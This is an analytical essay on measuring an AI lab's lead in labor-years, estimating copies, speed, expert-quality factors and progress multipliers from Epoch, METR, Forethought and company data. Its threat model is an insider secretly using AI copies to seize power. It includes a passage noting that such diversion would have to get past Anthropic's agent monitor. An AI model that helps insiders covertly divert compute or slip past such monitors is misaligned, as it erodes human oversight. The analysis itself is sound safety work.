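# Measuring a technology lead in AI labor-years rather than calendar time

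## What a lead in labor-years is, and which lead to measure

A technology lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of another. In artificial intelligence, people usually state it in months, as when one company's best model can do today what another's will do next spring. Months are a fair measure of the advantage for most products, because both companies employ people, who do about as much work in a month at one company as at the other. An advanced AI model is different because it can do the work itself. Its owner can run thousands of copies at once, day and night, each working faster than a person thinks. A company with such a model may be able to do years of expert work during a lead of a few months, and the number of months gives little idea how many years.

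Earlier secret projects had no such workforce. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to find physicists, engineers and construction crews, move them to closed sites and keep them quiet. Skilled recruits were scarce, took years to train, and could refuse, leave or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can withhold their help, and that an AI workforce would remove this dependence. Forethought is considering AI that beats top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. It estimates that if such systems need no more computation than a human brain, a company in 2030 could afford millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock and able to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. That condition is very uncertain, and Forethought says these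 abilities are far beyond present systems. But using AI in place of scarce recruits requires only a model good enough to do some expert work and enough chips to run many copies of it.

The people who stand to gain most are insiders with privileged access to a model that nobody else has. Forethought worries that a chief executive or senior official could reserve the newest model for a small circle, citing security or productivity, and set its copies to work on weapons, hacking or political strategy, with no human engineers involved who might blow the whistle. How much the circle could achieve depends on how much work it gets done before anyone else has a comparable model. The amount of work also matters for harmless purposes, such as when a company wants to use its lead to do safety research or repair vulnerable software.

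### From labor to progress

Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and confusing them can inflate a lead by a factor of a hundred. The first is a plain count of work. Call one running session of an AI model, working on one task at a time, a copy. Then

gross labor-years = copies × speed relative to a human × hours run ÷ 1,800

where 1,800 is the number of hours a person works in a year. (How many copies a company can run depends mostly on its chips.) Gross labor-years treat an hour of bad work like an hour of good work, so the second quantity corrects for that:

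expert labor-years = gross labor-years × quality factor

The quality factor is the share of the output that is worth as much as an expert's. The third quantity measures how far the work has advanced:

progress-years = calendar time × progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster the work advances than it would with the human staff alone. Progress-years are therefore the years the human staff alone would have needed to make the same progress.

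Suppose a toy laboratory of ten people runs 100 AI copies at twice human speed for 900 hours, half a working year. The copies deliver 100 gross labor-years. If a fifth of that work meets an expert's standard, they deliver 20 expert labor-years. The ten people deliver 5 in the same time, so the laboratory now gets 25 labor-years of work instead of 5. Some of the copies will have duplicated one another's work, and some will have waited for tests to finish, so five times the labor doesn't necessarily mean that research goes five times as fast or that the half-year contained two and a half years of progress. If the true multiplier is 2, the half-year contained one progress-year. The same half-year can therefore be described correctly as 100 gross labor-years, 20 expert labor-years or 1 progress-year, so a figure given only in "years" is ambiguous.

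The first two formulas are simple multiplications. The hard step is getting from expert labor-years to the progress multiplier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of that model, Anthropic expects that, with other factors held constant, doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or output per hour, because each addition to research effort brings a smaller return. Anthropic defines its alarm threshold for AI that automates research in terms of the multiplier, as roughly two years of AI progress in one. It counts only the acceleration that comes from the AI, not from extra staff or computing power. The progress multiplier should exclude those contributions too, or a company that simply hired more people would seem to have AI that speeds up research more.

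Which quantity to use depends on the task. If the copies are searching thousands of separate programs for security flaws, expert labor-years are close to the right measure, since they can search the programs at the same time. If they are trying to build the next model, progress-years are a better measure. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a related conversion from short calendar leads to long ones.

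### Ahead of whom

A calendar lead is the time a rival will need to match what the leader can do today, so it has to be measured against a specific rival. Which rival to choose depends on the concern. If the concern is criminals getting hold of a capability, the relevant rivals are models that anyone can download. If it is competition, they are other companies. If it is an insider seizing power, they are those who could stop it, namely the government and the insider's colleagues.

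Downloadable models, usually called open-weight or open, are the best measured. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones, which their owners keep on their own servers, by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Newer figures exist for particular skills. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, and on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

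| Published | What the tests covered | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking and cyber defense | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning (furniture assembly) | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defense | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

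The lag is longer in cyber than in general capability, and within cyber it depends on the length of the task. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. The American government's testing center, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. AISI reports that the gap was 6 to 10 months for earlier open models and has since narrowed. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it neither confirms nor refutes the narrowing.

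These numbers measure how long ago a closed model first reached the score that an open model has now. A calendar lead is defined as the time the open model will need to reach the closed model's current level, which can be much longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) collects data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that show the difference. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Similarly, Epoch's 8-point gap is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. A follower may well make the same improvement faster than OpenAI did, since others have already shown that it can be done. Still, a four-month lag is compatible with an eight-month lead, so anyone who quotes the smaller number should say which of the two it is.

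Rival companies are much closer together, at least in the models they sell. In Epoch's table, Claude Opus 4.7, released in mid-April 2026, is level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released six weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April, scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. Even these small lags may be noise, since the margins of error extend from roughly three points below a model's score to eight above it.

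However, released models are the wrong thing to compare if companies hold back their best work. In late February 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within a point and a half of one another on Epoch's index. On February 24, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company describes as a striking leap over its best public model. The three companies looked tied on the index that week, but outsiders could not tell whether they really were, because they could not see what any of them was running internally.

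The gap between internal use and public release is therefore itself a lead, and two cases from 2026 are well dated. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after staff started using it. The company declined to release it generally and gave it to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, who could use it only for cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the relevant blocks, and only a few trusted partners got it. The public had caught up with those partners for ordinary office work, but not in the domains that matter most for an abuse of power.

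OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the public faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave an early public account of its strength on August 7, reporting internal tests from the preceding few days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to September 3, so the gap was at least 27 days. At launch, OpenAI said that it had rolled the model out to its own staff "weeks before". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that part of the delay was deliberate. The company held back some of the development and the release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. On August 28, six days before Astra came out, OpenAI also restarted a large paused training run. Leads of this kind renew themselves, because insiders may be some way into the next model by the time outsiders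 get the current one.

They may also be getting longer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI meaningfully speeds up research has every reason to keep it private, so some important systems may never be released. On November 24, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reporting that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. People inside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources are anonymous and don't give the gap in months, so the report is better evidence that the gap is growing than of its size. If the companies did stop releasing frontier models, the lead would last until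 another developer caught up, rather than ending at release.

Governments are harder to place. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organizations, so some officials knew roughly what it could do. Such access depends on the companies' goodwill, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes, and it is only for testing. An agency that can query a model for a few weeks learns something about the leader's workforce but does not acquire one of its own.

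Between colleagues at the same company, the calendar lead can nearly vanish while the labor lead stays enormous. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether Mythos Preview might damage its systems before opening the model to widespread internal use, and a day is a negligible head start. But colleagues can have different levels of access. Someone decides who may use the "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, which has no safeguards, and someone decides who gets the chips. Measured in labor-years, an executive who can assign tens of thousands of copies is far ahead of an engineer who can run a dozen, even if both get the same model on the same morning.

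### A worked example

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its 1,000 human researchers do 500 labor-years of work in that time. It also runs 30,000 copies of its unreleased model, each at ten times human speed.

These inputs are illustrative round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and none is an estimate of any real company. Six months is somewhat long for a lead over another large developer, judging by released models, and about right for the lag of open models in cyber. Readers can substitute other values, such as three months or 5,000 copies.

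By definition, the human staff alone make half a progress-year of progress in six months. A multiplier of 2 would make it one progress-year, and a multiplier of 10 would make it five. The multiplier has to measure progress rather than gross labor, which would give a much larger lead. Thirty thousand copies at ten times human speed look like 300 extra researchers for each human researcher, even before counting nights and weekends, and half a year times 300 is 150 years of gross labor.

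## Count the copies, their speed and their hours

The figure of 150 years of gross labor is based on assumed values for the number of copies (30,000) and their speed (tenfold). An outsider assessing a real company has to estimate the number of copies, their speed and their hours. Published estimates of how many copies one company could run range from tens of thousands to ten billion. They differ so much partly because they refer to different years and different computers, and partly because some count running sessions while others count the human workers those sessions could match.

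### Four ways to count copies

One way is to compare a company's computers with the human brain. Engineers measure computing power in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Forethought uses a projection by Epoch AI that the largest AI company in 2030 will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. Each can do 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If the company can use 40 percent of that in practice, it has about 10^23 FLOP per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so the company could run between

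10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million copies

and

10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion copies.

The range is wide because the number of operations needed to match the brain depends on how much of its electrical and chemical activity a computer would have to imitate, and nobody knows how much that is. Forethought favors the upper end of the range, or even more copies. It thinks recent AI progress makes low estimates of the brain's computation more plausible, and it expects further reductions in compute, for instance from sending easy requests to smaller models. All of this depends on AI being as efficient as the brain.

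Tom Davidson, one of the three people who wrote the Forethought report, had earlier used a method that needs no brain. A company that has just trained a model owns the computers that trained it, and can use them to run the model. In 2023 he did the arithmetic for OpenAI's GPT-4 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI. Outside estimates put the training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Davidson assumed that it took four months, or about 10^7 seconds, so the computers must have delivered 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word, and he reckoned that each token cost GPT-4 about 10^12 FLOP. Hence

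3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 = 3 million tokens per second,

which is enough for 3 million tasks at one token a second, or 300,000 tasks at ten. The computers did not have enough memory for 300,000 sets of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They didn't need it, because one set of weights can serve many tasks at once.

The number of copies also rises as training runs get bigger. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a company that uses 100 times as much computation for training, making the model ten times as large and training it on ten times as much data. If training takes as long as before, the company needs computers 100 times as powerful. Each token takes ten times as much computation to produce, so the computers can run ten times as many copies. Davidson used the same reasoning to predict millions of copies for GPT-5 and tens of millions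 for GPT-6. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, less than Davidson had assumed even for GPT-4, which allows more copies on the same chips.

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson raised the objection to his own method that an early system might have to think step by step through a thousand tokens to match one second of a researcher's work. He replied that labor would still be abundant. In his toy example, computers produced 40 million tokens a second, so even at a thousand tokens for each second of human work, they would do the work of 40,000 people. The leading AI companies had hundreds of researchers at the time.

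Once a model is in wide use, its output gives a more direct count. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they also calculated the total from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for outside software that uses OpenAI's models, the total was about 20 trillion tokens. They settled on an estimate of 19 trillion.

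Epoch AI converted tokens into workers by dividing by the number a person gets through in a working day, and the result depends heavily on how that number is measured. If people think at 380 words a minute, eight hours of thinking comes to 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5's output equaled that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks from the testing organization METR that take a skilled human an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which lowers the equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that GPT-5 could do. The brain comparison, using a mid-range estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, gives about 100,000 for the same chips, 70 times fewer.

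Token counts can also be used to estimate the price of AI labor. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 did an hour's task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. A labor-year of 1,800 hours therefore cost $1,800 to $18,000. Someone who knows only a company's computing budget can divide it by that price, so $100 million would have bought roughly 5,600 to 56,000 labor-years. This estimate uses the price customers paid in 2025, while the company itself pays only its costs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a running list of the institute's research, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. However, a company's lead comes from its newest model, which may cost much more than an older level of performance.

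Finally, a company may publish its own count. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (Soni, September 2026) reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. Anthropic could count these agents directly, so the figure involves much less guesswork than the others, though it comes from the company and covers a single platform. It also doesn't include the agents' speed. The running example uses the same number of copies, but its other inputs are unrelated to Anthropic.

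### Hours and speed

A year has 8,760 hours, and a person works about 1,800 of them, so an AI copy that never stops works 4.9 times as many hours as a person, before accounting for its speed. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers already includes nights, because Denain and colleagues divided the tokens of a full day by those of an eight-hour workday, so multiplying it by 4.9 would count the nights twice.

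Speed is harder to define, because the human baseline depends on what the person is doing. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about one token a second. Reading at 250 words a minute is five or six tokens a second, and thinking at Epoch's 380 words a minute is a little over eight. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at ten words, or about 13 tokens, a second. "Ten times human speed" can therefore mean anything from 10 to 130 tokens a second. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a powerful model to work at "roughly 10x-100x human speed", in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*.

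Computers can already produce text at such rates. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) tests hardware at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, speeds that correspond to services on the market for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten times Epoch's figure for thinking speed is 83 tokens a second, which is between the two faster speeds.

A model that writes ten times as fast as a person thinks does not necessarily finish its work ten times as fast. At 83 tokens a second, GPT-5 would have needed 20 minutes to produce 100,000 tokens and more than three hours to produce a million. On METR's hour-long tasks, it would therefore have worked between three times as fast as the human and three times as slowly, leaving aside the time its tools took to run. To finish these tasks ten times as fast as the human, it would have had to produce roughly 280 to 2,800 tokens a second. Artificial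 Analysis plans to test gpt-oss-120b, an open model, at speeds of up to 2,000 tokens a second, so speeds in this range seem plausible for at least some models. The formula for gross labor-years should use the speed at which a model finishes work, because an estimate based on tokens per second is likely to be too high.

With hours and speed included, the estimates can at least go into the same unit.

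| Computers and model | Copies | Speed | Gross labor-years per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI company, 2030 | 1 million to 10 billion | 1 (assumed) | 5 million to 50 billion | Forethought |
| GPT-4 on its training computers | 300,000 | 1 (assumed) | 1.5 million | Planned Obsolescence |
| GPT-5 on OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million workers on eight-hour days | Included | 11 million | Epoch AI |
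| 6 percent of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 (forecast) | 1 million | 50 | 240 million | AI 2027 |
| Anthropic's main internal platform, August 2026 | 30,000 | Unknown, here 1 | 146,000 | Soni |

The last column is calculated from each source's figures. Anthropic's row is the smallest largely because it shows what one company was using on one platform, while the other rows show what a company could run if it used the chips for nothing else. The exception is AI 2027's forecast, which sets aside only 6 percent of the company's computing power but assumes much more efficient models and chips specialized for running them.

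### Faster copies are fewer copies

On the same chips, a company has to run fewer copies if it runs them faster. Davidson's rule of thumb in Planned Obsolescence was that chips able to run 10 million copies at human speed could instead run 1 million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times. Under this rule, the number of copies multiplied by their speed stays the same, and so do gross labor-years.

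On real chips, the trade-off between speed and number of copies is worse than that. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and it can use one reading for many sessions if it handles them together. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip therefore produces the most total text when it serves many users at once. Each user then receives text more slowly. A company that wants fast copies has to run fewer sessions on each chip, which lowers the chip's total output.

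Artificial Analysis built its benchmark around this trade-off. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which run for up to 200 turns, and adds agents until the system can no longer keep each one at the target speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rack of chips can run 1,000 agents at 20 tokens a second each, but only 60 agents at 180 tokens a second. The fast agents are nine times as quick, but the rack's total output falls from 20,000 tokens a second to 10,800, so the company loses nearly half its labor. That can still be worthwhile when each step of a job depends on the one before.

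The benchmark measures how many fewer agents each chip and each megawatt of electricity can support when the agents run faster. Artificial Analysis plans to add the number of agents per dollar of rented hardware, which would show what a faster copy costs. An estimate that takes its number of copies from a slow service and its speed from a fast one overstates the labor, possibly by a lot.

### Why the usable number is smaller

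Some of the agents in any count are idle. An agent that has started a test or a long calculation still counts as a running session while it waits for the result. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. Most were evidently active, but the 80 seconds between decisions could include a lot of waiting as well as thinking.

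Counts based on tokens have a different problem. The model rereads the conversation so far each time an agent takes a step, so most of an agent's tokens are repeats. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens there were reused stored text. Dividing all those tokens by 240,000 a day would give at least six times as many workers as dividing only the new ones.

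Reusing stored text takes little computation, but the text takes up memory, which can run out before arithmetic capacity does. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that chips running agents can have spare arithmetic capacity and spare bandwidth (the rate at which they move data to and from memory) but no room in memory for another session. Operators can shift part of a long conversation to slower memory, as SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes, if they can move it back and forth efficiently.

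FLOP alone are therefore a poor measure of the number of agents, and an estimate based on them can be too high or too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the extra growth came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But the 4.6-fold figure is modeled, not measured. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch checked its predictions against real use of Kimi K3, an open model, one of the Blackwell chips delivered about half of what Epoch had predicted.

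Based on chip memory, Epoch estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. No single company would have all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. At that share, the three together could run 7 to 51 million agents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top companies' share may become much larger within a few years.

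Most of a company's chips are also in use for other work. About 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments. Davidson's method assumes that the training computers are available to run copies, which is true only if the company delays training its next model. The company also has to keep some computers for the experiments that the copies propose. The chips that run models serve paying customers, so moving them to internal work means giving up sales. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If OpenAI had reserved 6 percent of its computing power for internal work in 2025, the share in AI 2027's forecast, Epoch's 7 million digital workers would have shrunk to about 1 million.

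### The running example

The company in the example has already set its 30,000 copies aside for its own research. Half a year has 4,380 hours, so

30,000 copies × 10 × 4,380 hours ÷ 1,800 hours = 730,000 gross labor-years.

Counting nights and weekends raises the gross labor per human researcher from 150 years to 730. That figure does not yet account for how much of the labor is as good as an expert's.

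A company the size of OpenAI in 2025 could have supplied the computing power for the 30,000 copies. If ten times human speed means 83 tokens a second, the copies produce about 216 billion tokens a day, or 1 percent of the 19 trillion a day that Epoch estimated for GPT-5. If ten times human speed means finishing METR's tasks ten times as fast as a person, the copies need between 4 and 38 percent. The actual share would be higher because fast copies use chips less efficiently.

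The total is only as reliable as its inputs. If the copies are idle half the time, it falls to 365,000 labor-years. If they write at 83 tokens a second but need as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, they work at 0.3 to 3 times human speed, and the total is between 22,000 and 220,000. With a three-month lead and 5,000 copies, still at ten times human speed, the total is 61,000.

An insider would control only part of this workforce, but quietly diverting 1 percent of it would provide 300 copies and, over six months, 7,300 gross labor-years, nearly 15 times the human staff's 500. Hiding the diversion may be the harder part. Anthropic says that a monitor checks all of its agents' actions on the platform before they take effect, and that its staff review about 50 of the most serious cases a week. An insider would have to get past such checks or be in charge of them.

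## Convert machine work into expert work

To convert the running example's 730,000 gross labor-years into expert labor-years, we must estimate the quality factor, the share of the work that is worth as much as an expert's. Ideally, a company would give the same large sample of its work to its experts and its AI copies and compare the results. Most evidence is less direct. Some researchers test models on tasks with known human completion times, others ask experts how long a piece of AI work would have taken them, and a few have experts judge finished research.

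### Tasks that people have timed

METR's task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

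chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The exponent b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the chance of success is 80 percent at a quarter of h, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours.

In early 2026, the 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours as the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview. When METR added that model in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model succeeds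 at most of the longest tasks, its 50 percent horizon is longer than those tasks and must be extrapolated.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

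A long horizon does not translate directly into a high quality factor. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the software may need much less time. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can score, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

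Success rates on a company's own work are more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35 percent. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

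Naam calculates 80 percent horizons from such company data and gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. He concludes that the charts based on METR's tasks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. But an 80 percent horizon is a harsh standard for counting labor. A model that succeeds at almost half of its three-hour tasks does a lot of useful work if someone can tell which results are correct.

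Telling them apart takes time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people must spend considerable effort correcting. If failed work is worthless and an expert checks every result, then

quality factor = success rate − (checking time ÷ task length)

If a check takes half an hour, the factor for a three-hour task with a success rate of 46 percent is 0.46 − 0.17 = 0.29. If the check takes 83 minutes, the factor is zero, and using the machine saves the expert no time on average. The half-hour is an invented figure, and real checking times must vary enormously. An expert can confirm in seconds that a program runs faster, but may need days to find the flaw in an argument.

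### Why short tasks do not add up to a long project

A company could report a quality factor of 0.29 on three-hour tasks and still make no progress on a year-long project. METR uses math problems to show how one long task differs from many short ones. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and many people could divide the problems and work on them simultaneously. In a real 1,000-hour task, such as debugging a complex system, each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand.

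Errors also accumulate over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and each must be right before the next can start, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish correctly in about 1 percent of attempts (0.8^20 = 0.012). To finish correctly half the time, it would need to get each step right 96.6 percent of the time. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than this. Still, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill for any single step.

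Running more copies of a model on the same task helps less than one might expect. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were pure chance, at least one of ten copies attempting the same task would almost certainly succeed, but extra attempts didn't help on the third that GPT-5 always failed.

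The quality factor therefore has to match the type of work. Searching thousands of separate programs for flaws consists mostly of short tasks, so success rates on short tasks are a fair guide. Those rates could be far too high for work on a new training method.

### Asking experts how long it would have taken

Another way to value a long piece of AI work is to ask how long an expert would have needed for it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Kosmos* for the "AI scientist" of the same name, which Edison Scientific developed. A researcher gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks for agents that analyze data or read papers. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks.

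The paper values a run in two ways. One is to count the steps. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. At 15 minutes a paper and two hours an analysis, a person would need

1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 707 hours,

or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. The other is to ask the academic groups that supplied the problems how long the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them. Their average answer was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months across seven answers.

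These groups know the subject, but they were working with the company, and scientists whose data Kosmos analyzed are among the paper's authors. An expert also has to imagine doing the work, which is difficult to do accurately. (When Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, METR called the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).)

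Neither method adjusts for mistakes. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4 percent of them accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent for data analysis and 82.1 percent for claims from the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that interpreted the results. Multiplying 6.14 months by 0.794 gives 4.9 months, which is probably still too high because a report's conclusions depend on its interpretations, and one wrong interpretation can make many correct calculations useless.

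Counting steps is also accurate only if the steps were necessary. A specialist might have known which 50 papers to read, and then most of the 375 hours of reading would be work that no human would have done. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether Kosmos chose the most promising analyses, and that it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Asking collaborators about the findings instead of the steps avoids this problem and gave a higher number, so unnecessary reading cannot fully explain the large estimates. But the collaborators' estimates of expert work only roughly doubled when the number of cycles quadrupled from five to twenty.

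Someone then has to check the report. The average report contains three or four findings with 25 claims each, and no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important. If each claim took two hours to check, the same time the paper allows for an analysis, the report would take 150 to 200 hours, or about a month. Subtracting that month would still leave several months of expert work from a half-day run, which is impressive even after a large discount for errors.

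Estimates of this kind already include the machine's speed. Ten agents working for 12 hours put in at most 120 agent-hours, so the two estimates imply roughly six to nine expert-hours per agent-hour. That ratio combines speed and quality, so using it as a quality factor and then multiplying by ten for speed would count the speed twice. The running example assumes ten times human speed and, below, a quality factor of 0.1, so each copy does one expert-hour of work per hour. Kosmos did several times better by its makers' estimate, though on prepared datasets and questions that suited it.

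### Judging finished research

A stricter test is to have AI do a whole research project and ask experts to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data a model receives. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

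The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the project's members, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

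The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also spent less than half of their budget for model use. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

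These results make a single quality factor hard to defend. As independent researchers on these two questions, the agents were worth almost nothing, apart from a few minor findings that interested the original authors. They would have been worth far more as engineers for a researcher who could recognize a dead end on the first day. The running example has only one human researcher for every 30 copies, and each copy works at ten times human speed, so most copies would have to work without such guidance.

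Two rejections are limited evidence. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also note that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that a computer can calculate. Companies have since released stronger models. But METR found a similar weakness with newer tests in its November update. According to Newsroom America, models had to design evaluations that METR could use, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

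### Checking, repeated mistakes and cheating

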